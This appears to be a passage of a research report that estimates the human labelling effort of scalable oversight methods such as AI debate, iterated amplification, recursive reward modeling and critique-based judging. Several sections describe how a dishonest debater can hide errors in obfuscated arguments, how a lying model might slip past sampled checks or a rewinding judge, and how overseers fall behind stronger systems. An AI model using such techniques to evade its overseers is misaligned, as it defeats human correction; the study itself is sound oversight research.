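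In the simplest version, Alice writes out every step of the procedure, including the answer a person would give at each step that requires human judgment. Bob names a step he thinks is wrong. The judge looks only at that step and consults a person if it involves human judgment. The number of consultations is constant, however long the procedure is. The debaters' work grows only slightly faster than the number of steps.

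The judge can ignore the rest because of cross-examination. A separate copy of the debater answers each question without having seen the others, so Alice cannot adjust her account of one step to fit what she said about another.

In the theory, both the debaters and the judge query the oracle. During training, the debaters would predict what people would say from what they have already learned. Only the judge's queries go to people, so the number of human judgments a debate needs equals the number of queries the judge makes. After training, the debate still runs, but without human judgments, and the system accepts Alice's output unless Bob objects.

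The constant bound on human judgments requires strong conditions. A person with enough time must be able to check the whole argument from beginning to end, and Alice must be able to write it all out. Both debaters must predict human judgments very accurately. The theorem also treats human answers as correct by definition, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when some of those answers are wrong.

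### When people give different answers

If people answer the same question differently, one consultation cannot settle a dispute. The 2023 paper covers this case with a second theorem, in which the oracle answers "yes" with some probability.

Suppose a researcher asks for a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice excludes one study and predicts that 75% of people would find a serious flaw in it. Bob objects, so the judge has to ask many people whether they see a serious flaw and check whether the share who do is close enough to 75%.

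The number of judgments needed grows with K², where K measures how strongly small changes in human answers affect the final result. If the probability of "yes" changes by at most δ on every question, the probability of the final result changes by less than K × δ. An argument with 100 steps that must all hold can have a K of about 100, so it needs about 10,000 times as many judgments as one with a K of 1. For a procedure with a million steps, the theorem saves judgments only if K is well below 1,000, the square root of a million.

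Even at K = 1, the number can be huge. The printed protocol sets d = 150K and has the judge take this many samples for the disputed step:

192 × d² × ln 100 = 192 × 150² × 4.6 ≈ 20 million.

The debate needs 20 million judgments because Alice's percentage must be right to within about a sixth of a percentage point. By comparison, an ordinary survey that is accurate to within 5 percentage points takes nearly 400 answers, or about 40 hours at 6 minutes each. A constant number of judgments can therefore still be too many to collect. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also checked the theorem with the proof software Lean, using different constants, and they advise readers to trust the Lean constants.

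### How many bits the judge reads

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits of the question and the debate that a judge must read to always reach the right verdict if one debater is honest. The judge in these proofs is a program that knows the computation, and there is no human oracle.

The computation is a circuit of simple gates. Each gate takes two bits and produces one. An AND gate, for example, produces 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. Suppose Alice claims that the final answer is 0 and Bob claims that it is 1. The debate then has three steps:

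1. Alice writes down the output of every gate.
2. Bob names a gate whose output does not follow from its inputs, or points out that Alice's own final output is 1.
3. The judge reads the name of the gate, Alice's output for it and its two inputs, and checks whether they fit together.

If Alice fills in every gate correctly, her final answer is correct. So if her answer is wrong, she made a mistake at some gate, and Bob can name it. If her answer is right and she filled in the gates honestly, Bob has no mistake to name.

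Naming one of s gates takes log₂(s) bits, and the judge reads three more at the gate itself. The number of bits is therefore at most

log₂(s) + 3.

For a computation with 2²⁰ (about a million) steps, this gives 20 + 3 = 23 bits. For 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) steps, it gives 43 bits.

| Steps in the computation | Bits that name the disputed step | Bits read at that step | Total bits | Steps checked |
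|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2¹⁰ (about a thousand) | 10 | 3 | 13 | 1 |
| 2²⁰ (about a million) | 20 | 3 | 23 | 1 |
| 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) | 40 | 3 | 43 | 1 |

The 23 bits require only one expert judgment, which is whether the output at a single step follows from its two inputs. Twenty of the bits only identify that step, as a page and line number would. When the computation grows from a million steps to a trillion, identifying the step takes more bits, but the judge still checks one step.

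Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that the judge cannot read much less. Each bit the judge reads can determine where to look next, so a judge who reads ℓ bits can reach fewer than 2^ℓ different places. If the answer can depend on any of n input bits, the judge must be able to reach all of them, which requires reading at least log₂(n) bits. For an input of about a million bits, that is 20 bits. A judge who picks places at random and may be wrong up to a third of the time still needs at least log₂(n) − 3 bits, or 17 for the same input.

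The paper concludes that a million-bit input takes only around 20 queries, however complex the problem. But the upper bound depends on the length of the computation. If the number of steps is the square of the number of input bits, a million-bit input takes about a trillion steps and the bound is 43 queries. The difference hardly matters for the judge, but Alice would have to write out a trillion steps.

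The same method shortens the judge's own work. If the judge would need a long procedure to evaluate a debate, Alice writes that procedure out as well and Bob looks for a mistake in it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to show that logarithmically many bits are enough for every problem that efficient debate can solve. However, Alice can do this only if she knows the judge's procedure exactly, and nobody has a circuit for an expert's judgment. The researchers list human judgments about values, opaque judges and debaters with limited computing power as open problems. They also leave it to future experiments to test whether debates between real models need so few queries.

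### Mistakes that neither debater can find

The query-complexity proof assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob always finds the wrong step. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that human debaters arguing about physics problems often could not find it. A dishonest debater could build an argument that both sides knew contained an error, but neither could locate the error. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

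The simplest illustration is a number called RSA-2048. A fast test shows that it is a product of smaller primes, but finding them would take far too much computing power. A dishonest debater claims that it has no such prime factors below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but cannot tell which. If the debaters keep splitting the range, almost every claim about a smaller range is true, so a judge who checks one will probably find nothing wrong.

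A judge could learn to distrust this argument, because factoring is known to be hard. The physics arguments were harder to recognise. A dishonest debater builds one by picking several claims that sound relevant and each have about a 50% chance of being true even if the debater's answer is wrong. The argument then probably contains some false claims, and the debater can use them to support the wrong answer without knowing which they are.

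Honest arguments looked similar because they were also long. In two examples, the debaters had made about 30 claims after laying out less than half of an honest argument. The judge often needed to be at least 99% sure about a single claim to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

The number of judgments needed depends heavily on whether Bob knows where Alice's mistake is. Suppose Alice splits each claim into q smaller claims for d rounds, and only one path leads to the mistake. If Bob has to guess, he finds it with probability 1/q^d, so it takes about q^d debates to catch the mistake once. With ten claims per round and six rounds, that is a million debates, compared with one if Bob knows where the mistake is.

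Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can establish two kinds of argument: those small enough that random checking would find a mistake, and those robust enough that the conclusion is wrong only if the argument contains many mistakes. They believe many important decisions need arguments that fit neither description.

The 2023 protocol avoids the problem by requiring Alice to write out every step in a form that people could check. Bob can then compare each step with his prediction of human judgment. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that writing out every step can take far more text than an AI could produce, even when the AI's computation is short. Debaters then have to break the task into parts and explore only some of them, which brings the original problem back.

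### Estimating where the mistake might be

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that Bob does not have to find the mistake. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each one is true. Alice then chooses a claim where she thinks his estimate is too high or too low, and they continue with that claim. In the last round, a person's judgment determines who was right.

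Suppose Alice makes ten claims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. The claim Alice picks is probably true, in which case his estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides the mistake in the same way in the next round, he will be off by about one percentage point. Alice's score is proportional to Bob's errors, and she scores only when she correctly predicts their direction, so hiding a mistake gains her very little.

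The theorem's two main assumptions are that an honest Alice knows the answers to all the smaller claims and that she can find a stable argument, meaning one where small errors about the parts cause only small errors about the whole. If each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong, where ρ measures how sensitive the argument is to errors in its parts.

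For example, suppose two-thirds of the studies on a drug find that it works. A quarter of those studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. If each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the majority has at most a 4% chance of being wrong. But if a conclusion needs all ten of its supporting claims to be true, a 1% chance of error in each can add up to a 10% chance that the conclusion is wrong, so ρ is 10.

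Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that training gets a useful signal after about ρ^d debates instead of q^d. The table gives these numbers, without constant factors, for arguments that split each claim into ten.

| Rounds | Smallest claims in the full argument | Debates if Bob guesses | Debates if ρ = 4 | Debates if ρ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 16 | 4 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 256 | 16 |
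| 6 | 1 million | 1 million | 4,096 | 64 |
| 12 | 1 trillion | 1 trillion | 17 million | 4,096 |

The saving is large, but the number of debates still grows with the size of the argument, and each debate ends in a human judgment unless a trained predictor judges it instead. This is a much weaker result for N than a constant number of judgments.

When every claim in an argument must be true, ρ equals q and there is no saving. Barnes and Christiano described the honest physics arguments as long and relatively dependent on every step, so the new rules may not help with the kind of case that revealed the problem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using proof software for mathematical claims, which also depend on every step, and keeping debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. Mathematicians don't have to read the proofs that software can check.

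If Alice's argument is unstable, Bob can still win on average when she is wrong, but she may also lose when she is right. The protocol therefore rejects some correct answers to avoid accepting wrong ones. It also works only on average across questions, so an individual verdict can be wrong.

Bob's computing needs limit how many claims Alice can make at once. For q claims, they include a factor of 2^(3q), which is about 33,000 for five claims and over a billion for ten. Splitting claims into fewer parts reduces Bob's computation but adds rounds. A revision in July 2026 corrected an error in the theorem's definition of stability.

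### Checking one model without an opponent

Debate also assumes that one of the two models argues for the truth. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that this may be false and that the two models may differ in ability. They design protocols in which a judge questions a single model that might be lying.

This cannot work for tasks where the final answer depends on every human judgment being right, because the judge has to check all of them. Chen and colleagues therefore consider robust tasks, where the answer stays the same even if a small share ε of the human judgments change.

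A model that gives the wrong final answer on such a task must have misreported more than a share ε of the human judgments. The judge can then check a random sample. The chance that t checks all miss the misreported answers is at most

(1 − ε)^t.

Bringing this chance below 5% takes 29 checks if ε is 10% and 299 if ε is 1%. The number of checks doesn't depend on the size of the task, but each check is a complete human judgment, whereas the query-complexity proof counts bits. Removing the need to trust an opponent can therefore raise the number of judgments from one to dozens or hundreds.

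Sampling also requires reliable information about which queries the full computation would have made. The protocols of Chen and colleagues require the model to prove which queries these are. When later queries depend on earlier answers, one protocol needs a number of checks that also grows with the number of layers of dependence. Another keeps the number of checks near 1/ε, but is secure only against a cheating model with limited computing power. A third needs only one query if the oracle has a particular algebraic structure. People can give a database that structure, but there is no reason to think that human judgment has it.

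The robustness requirement rules out some of the tasks that motivated this research. One misplaced comma can ruin a contract, and a judge who checks 29 passages at random will probably miss it. Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks more robust by rephrasing questions or asking several people, which raises the number of judgments again.

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) makes the single-model approach more efficient. The judge saves the model's state, asks a question, restores the saved state and asks another. The model has no memory of the first question, so it cannot adjust its second answer to fit the first. The method fails if the model can store information somewhere that the judge does not restore. For robust tasks, the judge makes on the order of 1/ε oracle queries.

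One experiment tested the protocol on images of handwritten digits. The oracle was a small image classifier that classified digits from six pixels at a time with 59.4% accuracy. Each task was to decide whether the classifier would assign most of a set of six-pixel views to a particular digit. The median number of classifier answers the judge needed stayed between 74 and 80 as the number of views rose from 256 to 67 million.

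Most of those 74 to 80 queries are needed to meet a strict error target of about one in a trillion. At the experiment's typical robustness of about 31%, nine checks would keep the chance of missing a false answer below 5%.

On the larger tasks, the model being checked did about 60 times as much computing as a direct calculation. The ratio should be lower when each oracle query takes a lot of computing, because the queries here only looked up stored classifier answers, which took almost none. The judge took less computing time than direct calculation only at about seven million views or more.

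Guan and colleagues tested the protocol on toy tasks, using 50 images that they chose to meet their robustness requirement. They acknowledge that the judge could have estimated the majority without the model's help by sampling about as many views. The protocol would be useful for more complicated tasks, which they did not test.

Another difficulty with a human oracle is that the honest model in the theorem can consult the oracle as often as it likes, while a real model would have to predict millions of human answers. Even a completely honest model whose predictions match people's answers 99% of the time would pass 76 independent checks only 47% of the time. It would pass nine checks 91% of the time.

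### From a bound to human hours

The constant and logarithmic bounds apply to one debate, while N counts all the judgments in training. If training uses a million debates and people judge 5% of them once each, they make 50,000 judgments. These take 5,000 hours at 6 minutes each or 50,000 hours at an hour each, and both totals are consistent with the 2023 theorem. If each disputed step needs a survey of 400 people at 6 minutes each, the total is 2 million hours.

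The theorems give no estimate of how long a person needs to judge the disputed step. In the 2023 paper, the judge's computing time grows with the length of a single question, but a short question can still require hours of thought. Some steps should be quick to judge. In an example from the 2025 paper, a debate about a large change to a program ends in a dispute over which version of a software library is in use. A person can look that up without understanding the rest of the code. But whether one clause of a contract is fair may depend on the whole contract, and then the judge has to read much more than the clause.

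The disputed step may also be too hard to judge correctly. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) allows for this in a model of a person who questions an AI about one claim. The person accepts the claim if it passes enough checks and rejects it if it fails one. Each extra check makes the person less likely to accept a false claim, but also gives them another chance to reject a true one by mistake.

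In the example with 29 checks, suppose the person gets each check right 95% of the time and mistakes are independent. Even if the AI answers every question well, a true claim passes all 29 only 23% of the time. At 99% accuracy, it passes 75% of the time. If three people who are each right 95% of the time decide every check by majority vote, it passes 81% of the time, but the number of judgments rises from 29 to 87.

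Breaking a large check into small ones can help if the small ones are much easier. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a person checking the result of a matrix multiplication, a calculation on two tables of numbers. With the mental effort they assumed, five small random checks met their error targets, while doing the whole multiplication with the same total effort did not. Each small check gets only a fifth of the effort, so it has to be easy enough to do reliably with that much. The researchers ran simulations only with language models, so they did not measure how much easier the small checks are for people.

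## Judgment budgets of amplification and recursive reward modeling

The theorems about debate bound how much a judge has to check in each debate, but the 2018 papers on iterated amplification and recursive reward modeling contain no comparable bounds. Estimates of how much human judgment these two methods need have to come from one experiment on toy problems, arithmetic on how the methods work, and a few projects in which people judged AI output with AI help.

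### The human predictor

Iterated amplification would take an enormous number of human decisions if a person had to split up every training question. Christiano and colleagues therefore train a second model, called the human predictor, to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers.

Training runs four processes at the same time:

1. The person takes a sample of questions, asks the main model subquestions about each one and writes an answer. The system records every decision.
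2. The human predictor learns to predict those decisions.
3. The predictor takes the person's place on many more questions.
4. The main model learns to give the resulting answers directly, without subquestions.

At first the main model answers at random, so it can learn only from simple questions that the person answers without help. Once it has learned those answers, it becomes useful on slightly harder questions.

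Each round of amplification needs to produce only a small improvement. Christiano and colleagues argue that if ten copies working together do 10% better than one copy, the main model still has something to learn from. But at 10% a round, doubling the model's performance would take about seven rounds.

Like ordinary RLHF, amplification needs human labeling throughout training, because the main model's answers change as it improves and the predictor has to learn how the person responds to the new ones.

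### Five toy tasks

Christiano and colleagues tested the scheme on five problems from computer science. In one, a fixed rule shuffles up to 64 items, and the model must find where an item ends up after as many as 63 shuffles. To find its position after 32 shuffles, the decomposer asks where it is after 16, and then where an item starting there ends up after 16 more.

| Task | What the model had to find | Calls to the decomposer |
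|---|---|---|
| Expression evaluation | The value of a variable defined in terms of others | 6,000 |
| Permutation powering | An item's position after repeated shuffles | 7,000 |
| Wildcard search | The sum of all values that match a pattern | 10,000 |
| Union find | The label that belongs to a connected group of points | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | The distance between two points in a network | 24,000 |

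When the researchers trained a model directly on correct answers, it needed tens of millions of them. Even 10 million is 400 to 1,700 times the number of calls in the table. At 6 minutes an item, people would need 2,400 hours for 24,000 calls and a million hours for 10 million answers. Amplification took at worst modestly more training steps than direct training, and about twice as much computation per question because the predictor had to generate the examples.

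The counts are of calls to a computer program, because no people took part. The researchers wrote the rules for splitting each problem by hand, so the predictor had to imitate something simple and perfectly consistent. They expected realistic tasks to need far more calls, since imitating a person might require a high-quality language model. They still expected learning to split questions to be much less demanding than learning to answer them directly.

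The paper also does not make entirely clear whether each call in the table is a single call to the predictor or covers a whole question. Each question took between 3 and 10 calls to the predictor, so if the table counts whole questions, the program made between 18,000 and 240,000 separate decisions per task.

### What the predictor saves

Suppose every question splits into three subquestions, and the questions at the bottom are simple enough to answer directly. If people handle every question, and handling one counts as one decision, a tree with L levels below the top takes

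1 + 3 + 3² + … + 3^L = (3^(L+1) − 1) / 2

decisions. With five levels that is 364, or 36 hours at 6 minutes each. With ten levels it is 88,573, or about 8,900 hours, which is more than five years of one person's work. All of this would go into answering a single top-level question.

With the predictor, people label only enough single steps to train it. If 20,000 steps are enough, labeling them takes 2,000 hours, regardless of how many questions the main model then trains on. The same 20,000 steps would cover 55 complete trees with five levels, or less than a quarter of one tree with ten.

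The depth of the tree no longer appears in this budget, but it can still affect how many steps the predictor needs. In the toy tasks, many subquestions were smaller versions of the question above them. Christiano and colleagues also sketch the realistic case of comparing two designs for a city's public transport. Its subquestions include forecasting passenger numbers, finding comparable construction projects and estimating interest rates. The predictor would need examples of how to split each kind of question, some of them from engineers or economists.

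If such a tree contained 200 kinds of question and the predictor needed 500 examples of each, people would label 100,000 steps, which would take 10,000 hours at 6 minutes each. Extra levels would add to this total only if they introduced new kinds of question, though a harder task probably does introduce some.

A deeper tree also gives the predictor more chances to make a mistake. If any one mistake ruined the answer, then to have an even chance of answering correctly, the predictor could make only one mistake in about 525 decisions with five levels, and one in about 128,000 with ten. More accuracy usually takes more training examples. Many questions need less accuracy than this, for example when the answer is an average of several estimates. In the toy tasks, accuracy fell slightly with each extra level, because a correct answer needed several correct subanswers.

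All of this assumes that people can split real problems usefully, which the toy experiments do not test. Ought, which lists its work on this question in *Factored Cognition*, ran experiments with people, including one from 2020 on evaluating arguments about movie reviews one step at a time. In 2021, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* still called it an open question how far natural tasks can be split up.

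### Adding up the levels

Recursive reward modeling needs human judgments at every level, because people have to train each helper model before it can help them judge the next one. Leike and colleagues give no formula for the total, but their set-up implies one:

N = Σₖ Σⱼ n(k, j).

Here k is the level, j is one of the tasks at that level, and n(k, j) is the number of human judgments needed to train a model on that task. If each of these judgments takes t(k, j) minutes, the time before overhead, with one person per judgment, is

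H = Σₖ Σⱼ n(k, j) × t(k, j) / 60.

In the example of the model that writes fantasy novels, suppose four helpers check the plot, the characters, the grammar and the flow of the prose. Each helper needs 10,000 judgments of 3 minutes, or 2,000 hours for all four. People then use the helpers to judge 10,000 novels at 15 minutes each, which takes another 2,500 hours.

Without the helpers, judging 10,000 novels at 12 hours each would take 120,000 hours. The helpers raise N from 10,000 to 50,000 but cut H to 4,500 hours.

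The 3-minute figure is the weak point in this example. A person can check a paragraph's grammar in that time, but cannot check a plot summary without having read the novel. The plot helper therefore needs its own helpers, such as models that summarise single chapters, and people have to train those too.

If every task needed four helpers of its own, three levels would contain 21 tasks and five levels would contain 341. The total would grow much more slowly if several tasks could share a helper. Leike and colleagues suggest that all the models might share parameters or be copies of one model, in which case judgments on one task could reduce the number of judgments needed on others.

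The helpers must also cover everything that matters about the output. If nobody assesses whether a novel is original, training may push originality in any direction. Leike and colleagues propose having one model suggest how to divide the evaluation and another point out what the plan omits. People would have to train these models too, which adds two more tasks to the sum.

### A smaller share of a larger job

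Leike and colleagues expect the user to do a smaller share of the evaluation work as the levels increase. They expect the user's contribution to become more abstract, with trusted models filling in the details. The user's hours could still increase, because this expectation is only about their share of the work.

Suppose evaluating one output takes 1 hour of work at the first level, 10 hours at the second and 100 hours at the third, with models' work counted as the time a person would need to do it. If the user's share of the work falls from 100% to 50% and then to 25%, the user's time rises from 1 hour to 5 and then to 25. To keep it at 1 hour, the share would have to fall to 10% and then to 1%. Total human time would still rise with each added level, because people have to judge a new model at each one.

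Leike and colleagues leave open how much feedback is needed, which they say ultimately depends on how well reward models generalise. They do estimate the cost of annotating the longer films listed on the Internet Movie Database, which run for about 500,000 hours in total. At ten hours of labeling per hour of film, the work would take 5 million hours and cost $50 million. Those 5 million hours are slightly less than the low estimate of the hours Mercor was buying per year in 2026, though Mercor's workers earned far more than the $10 an hour assumed here.

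They also point out that non-experts can often give feedback, which could keep expert hours low at the lower levels. At the top level, someone still has to judge from the helpers' reports whether the overall result is good, and for a medical or engineering task that person may need to be a specialist.

Evidence from practice is limited. The 2026 review *Trustworthy Agentic AI* calls it premature to rank debate, recursive reward modeling and process reward models for AI agents in commercial use.

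### When errors pass upwards

A helper's mistake can mislead the person relying on the helper, and the next model then learns from that person's wrong judgment. Leike and colleagues say that whether such errors accumulate is an important open question.

Suppose each level adds a 1% error rate and also passes on errors from the level below. If half of those errors are passed on, the total rate never exceeds 2%. If they double at each level, the total rate rises from 1% to 3%, 7%, 15% and 31% over five levels.

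Leike and colleagues suggest using several models together, or training models to look for mistakes, so that errors shrink from one level to the next. To check this, a developer needs some judgments made without the helpers, which are the slow judgments the scheme was meant to avoid. In the novel example, reading 200 of the 10,000 novels in full would take 2,400 hours and raise the total from 4,500 to 6,900. If the audit found an error rate of 5%, the true rate would probably be within about 3 percentage points of that.

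A stronger model may need more of these checks. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) summarises a 2025 study of four oversight games, including debate and a search for hidden flaws in code. Overseers succeeded most often in debate for a given gap in strength between overseer and system, but they succeeded less often in all four games as the system became stronger. A developer could keep that gap narrow by using smaller steps between levels, but each extra level would need its own judgments.

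Training a model to search for weaknesses in the reward model also creates work, because a person has to review the failures it finds. Leike and colleagues warn that even if this method fixes the problem, it may need more data than a developer can feasibly collect.

### Summarizing books in pieces

OpenAI's 2021 book summarisation project was an early large test of these ideas with people. A simple program divided each book into about 200 passages without human decisions. A model summarised the passages, then summarised groups of 10 to 13 summaries, and repeated this until one summary covered the whole book. People wrote or compared summaries at individual points in this tree, and the model did the rest.

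The labelers made about 100,000 demonstrations and comparisons. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* also gives unusually detailed timings:

| Work | Time |
|---|---|
| Reading a passage | 2.5 minutes |
| Writing a summary of it, after reading | 4 minutes |
| Comparing two summaries of it, after reading | 1.5 minutes |
| One comparison in a set of three, including reading | 1.8 minutes |
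| Reading a whole book | Over 12 hours |
| Writing a summary of a whole book, after reading | Over 1 hour |

If all 100,000 labels were comparisons of passage summaries in sets of three, they took 3,000 hours. The researchers estimated that people could have summarized at most 2,000 books in the same time, which at 13 hours a book gives an upper limit of about 26,000 hours. The true figure is probably well inside this range, because the labels included demonstrations and higher-level comparisons, which took longer.

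Splitting the task up saved time only because the model wrote nearly all the lower summaries in the tree, so a person could give a useful judgment in minutes on a text that summed up hours of reading. If people had written every summary themselves, a single book would have taken them about 26 to 28 hours, twice as long as reading and summarising it in the ordinary way.

For part of the project, the researchers collected labels only on the first 10 to 13 passages of each book and the summary that combined them. A model trained on these labels did about as well on whole books as models trained on labels from every level. The number of judgments therefore did not have to grow with the length of the book. This is the best evidence that people need to label only a sample of the steps, although every step in this project was the same kind of task.

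The result may also mean that labels from the higher levels were poor. Labelers agreed with each other less when the summaries they worked from were incoherent. The last large model trained on the full tree was noticeably worse than the one before it, and the researchers could not explain why.

Errors accumulated, and labelers rated the final summaries well below those at any single step. The best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7 in just over 5% of cases and 5 out of 7 in over 15%, but on average they were significantly worse than human ones. The model, which could not see the rest of the chapter, reported a marriage proposal in a passage of *Pride and Prejudice* where a character asks for the heroine's hand for a dance.

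A time-saving rule contributed to this. Labelers judged each summary only against the text directly below it in the tree, so a good summary of a false summary counted as good. The researchers say it might have helped to let labelers check the book when something looked contradictory. Each judgment would then have taken longer, but there would have been fewer errors at the next level.

To evaluate the finished system independently, two labelers also read each of 40 recent books and wrote their own summaries. At 13 hours per labeler per book, this took at least 1,040 hours, not including the time spent rating the model's work.

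The project's models could read only about 2,000 tokens at a time, so dividing up the books helped them as well as the labelers. Later models can read a whole book at once, but a person still needs 12 hours to read one.

### Judging critiques instead of answers

In a newer version of the same idea, people judge criticism of an answer instead of the answer itself. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), Wen, Lou and colleagues tested whether judging gets easier at each level of criticism. They recruited 32 people with bachelor's degrees, most of them full-time data annotators, and gave them 64 multiple-choice questions in each of five subjects.

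Some participants answered a question directly. Others read two people's answers and wrote a critique with their own verdict. A third group read the answers and two critiques, then gave a verdict on the critiques.

| Subject | Answering | Judging two answers | Judging two critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49% right, 18.4 min | 58%, 17.0 min | 61%, 15.8 min |
| School mathematics | 66%, 14.6 min | 83%, 14.6 min | 91%, 15.5 min |
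| Chinese reading | 72%, 17.8 min | 79%, 13.9 min | 84%, 10.3 min |
| Patterns in figures | 65%, 16.7 min | 75%, 16.0 min | 80%, 15.0 min |
| Civil service exam | 70%, 16.3 min | 84%, 15.5 min | 86%, 12.6 min |

People who judged critiques were more accurate than people who answered directly, and in four of the five subjects they were also 10–42% faster. The researchers set a limit of 20 minutes per question but enforced it only through deadlines for whole batches, which may have made the times more alike.

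The total is much larger when people do the work at every level. Each verdict on two critiques requires two answers and two critiques, so it took between 74 and 87 minutes of human time in all. A majority vote among ordinary critiques, with about the same total effort, came within 0 to 4 percentage points of the same accuracy, a difference of fewer than three of the 64 questions. Most of the gain over direct answers could therefore have come from collecting more critiques instead of adding another level.

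The scheme saves human time if an AI does the lower levels. Wen and colleagues tested this on harder questions, with answers and critiques from two versions of the Qwen model. On mathematics, people working alone answered 43.8% of questions correctly and took 23.2 minutes. With two levels of output from the larger model, they answered 70.3% correctly and took 21.3 minutes. On an English test for language students, accuracy rose from 34.4% to 64.1% and the time fell from 22.4 to 15.5 minutes.

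Adding a third level made people less accurate in three of the four combinations of subject and model. People were more accurate than the AI output they were judging in 10 of 12 comparisons, but by at most 8.6 percentage points. The researchers had removed the questions that the models always or never got right, so these figures don't measure how much people would improve accuracy over the AI alone with an ordinary set of questions.

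A critique can also influence the people who read it. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a trial in which four people rated a research paper based on one AI critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings of one paper prove little, but the raters could have agreed more closely because they all read the same critique, in which case they would also share its mistakes.

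### Automating the second level

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, used two levels of judgment to train a model that writes mathematical proofs. Experts first scored proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, and a verifier model learned to predict the scores. The verifier could predict the right score while citing a mistake that wasn't in the proof. Experts therefore also scored the verifier's explanations, and another model learned to check whether the problems described in them were real.

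Shao and colleagues report that labeling proofs by hand took longer as the problems got harder and the mistakes subtler. To help, they showed the experts several of the verifier's analyses, because confirming a reported mistake is easier than finding one. Later they automated the confirmation too. The verifier analyzed each proof many times, and the system accepted a reported mistake only if most of the further checks confirmed it. The system sent unclear cases to experts or dropped them from the dataset.

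In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced all human labeling. The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and experts confirmed its proofs. Expert judgments had therefore taken longer as the problems got harder, while the number of expert labels fell to zero. Experts still checked quality, and the report does not give the number of proofs or explanations they scored in the earlier rounds, so nobody outside the company can calculate the expert hours.

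Mathematical mistakes are unusually easy to confirm. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) similarly relies on answers that are easy to check. It has a weaker model criticise a stronger model's answers, and keeps a critique only if the stronger model's revised answer is correct and the critique passes a rubric for relevance and usefulness. People do not have to judge the critiques, but the method still needs a way to determine which answers are correct.

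For writing and general advice, where such checks are rarely available, developers can try to extend a small number of human critiques to more data. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 12,000 comparisons with written human critiques and 48,000 that recorded only which answer was better. One model learned from the critiques which points a good assessment should cover, then wrote checklists for the other comparisons. The researchers used these checklists to train a reward model that explains its choices. On seven benchmarks, it beat the alternatives they trained for comparison.

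If a person takes 10 minutes to write a critique, the 12,000 critiques took 2,000 hours, and critiques for the other 48,000 comparisons would have taken another 8,000 hours.

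## Experiments on how many labels a model needs

The previous sections count the human judgments that developers bought or that a method's design requires, but a developer might be able to train an equally good model with fewer. Researchers test this by training the same model on different numbers of labels, or by changing how they collect them. Most of the labels in these experiments are comparisons, and nearly all come from AI models because measuring a trend with human labels would be too expensive.

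### Choosing which pairs to label

The largest reported saving in labels comes from Google DeepMind's *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), which tested four ways of collecting comparisons to train Gemma, a language model with 9 billion parameters. In the simplest, offline RLHF, the starting version of Gemma writes every pair of answers, and Gemma's training begins only when the reward model is finished.

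The most efficient method updates both models throughout:

1. The current language model writes 16 answers to each of 64 prompts.
2. For each prompt, the system selects the pair of answers whose comparison has the most uncertain outcome.
3. A judge chooses the better answer in each pair.
4. Both models learn from the 64 choices before the next 64 prompts.

The uncertainty estimate comes from 100 small networks attached to the reward model, which increase its size by less than 5%. They start with different random weights, so their predictions differ most where the existing labels leave the outcome uncertain. Each network predicts the probability that one answer will beat the other, and the system selects the pair of answers with the most variation in these predictions.

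One prompt asked whether a comment about water intake was positive or negative. The least varied pair of responses was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most varied was "positive" and "Neutral." Choosing between the first two would give the reward model almost no information about the right answer.

Earlier systems that updated continually tended to get much worse after some training. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant to the training signal. Without the constant, the signal for an answer is the predicted probability that it beats the alternative, minus one half.

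The method matched offline RLHF with 200,000 choices while using fewer than 20,000. At 6 minutes per choice, that would cut the work from 20,000 hours to under 2,000. Asghari and colleagues measured performance as the average probability, over 1,000 new prompts, that the judge would prefer the trained model's answer to the starting model's.

The researchers measured this tenfold saving, but they extrapolated the thousandfold saving in the same paper. They fitted curves to their results and projected that the efficient method with a million labels would match offline RLHF with a billion. They had only 200,000 training prompts, so the projection for offline RLHF extends to 5,000 times that number.

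Small changes to the curves would change the projection greatly. For the saving to grow from tenfold at 20,000 labels to a thousandfold at a million, offline training must need about 4.5 times as many labels to keep up each time the efficient method's labels double. If it needed only 3 times as many, the saving at a million labels would be about a hundredfold.

In this experiment, a reward model chose between answers in place of people. It was based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger model than Gemma, and had been trained on real human feedback. It scored both answers and then chose one at random, with probabilities based on the scores, so it sometimes picked the answer with the lower score. The same reward model also measured the final performance. The researchers used a large model in the hope that their results would carry over to people, but they did not test whether they do.

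Asghari and colleagues also tested a version that trained a new reward model after every 25,600 choices, and it did much better than offline RLHF. So developers who already collect comparisons in rounds would probably reduce the number of labels they need by less than a factor of ten.

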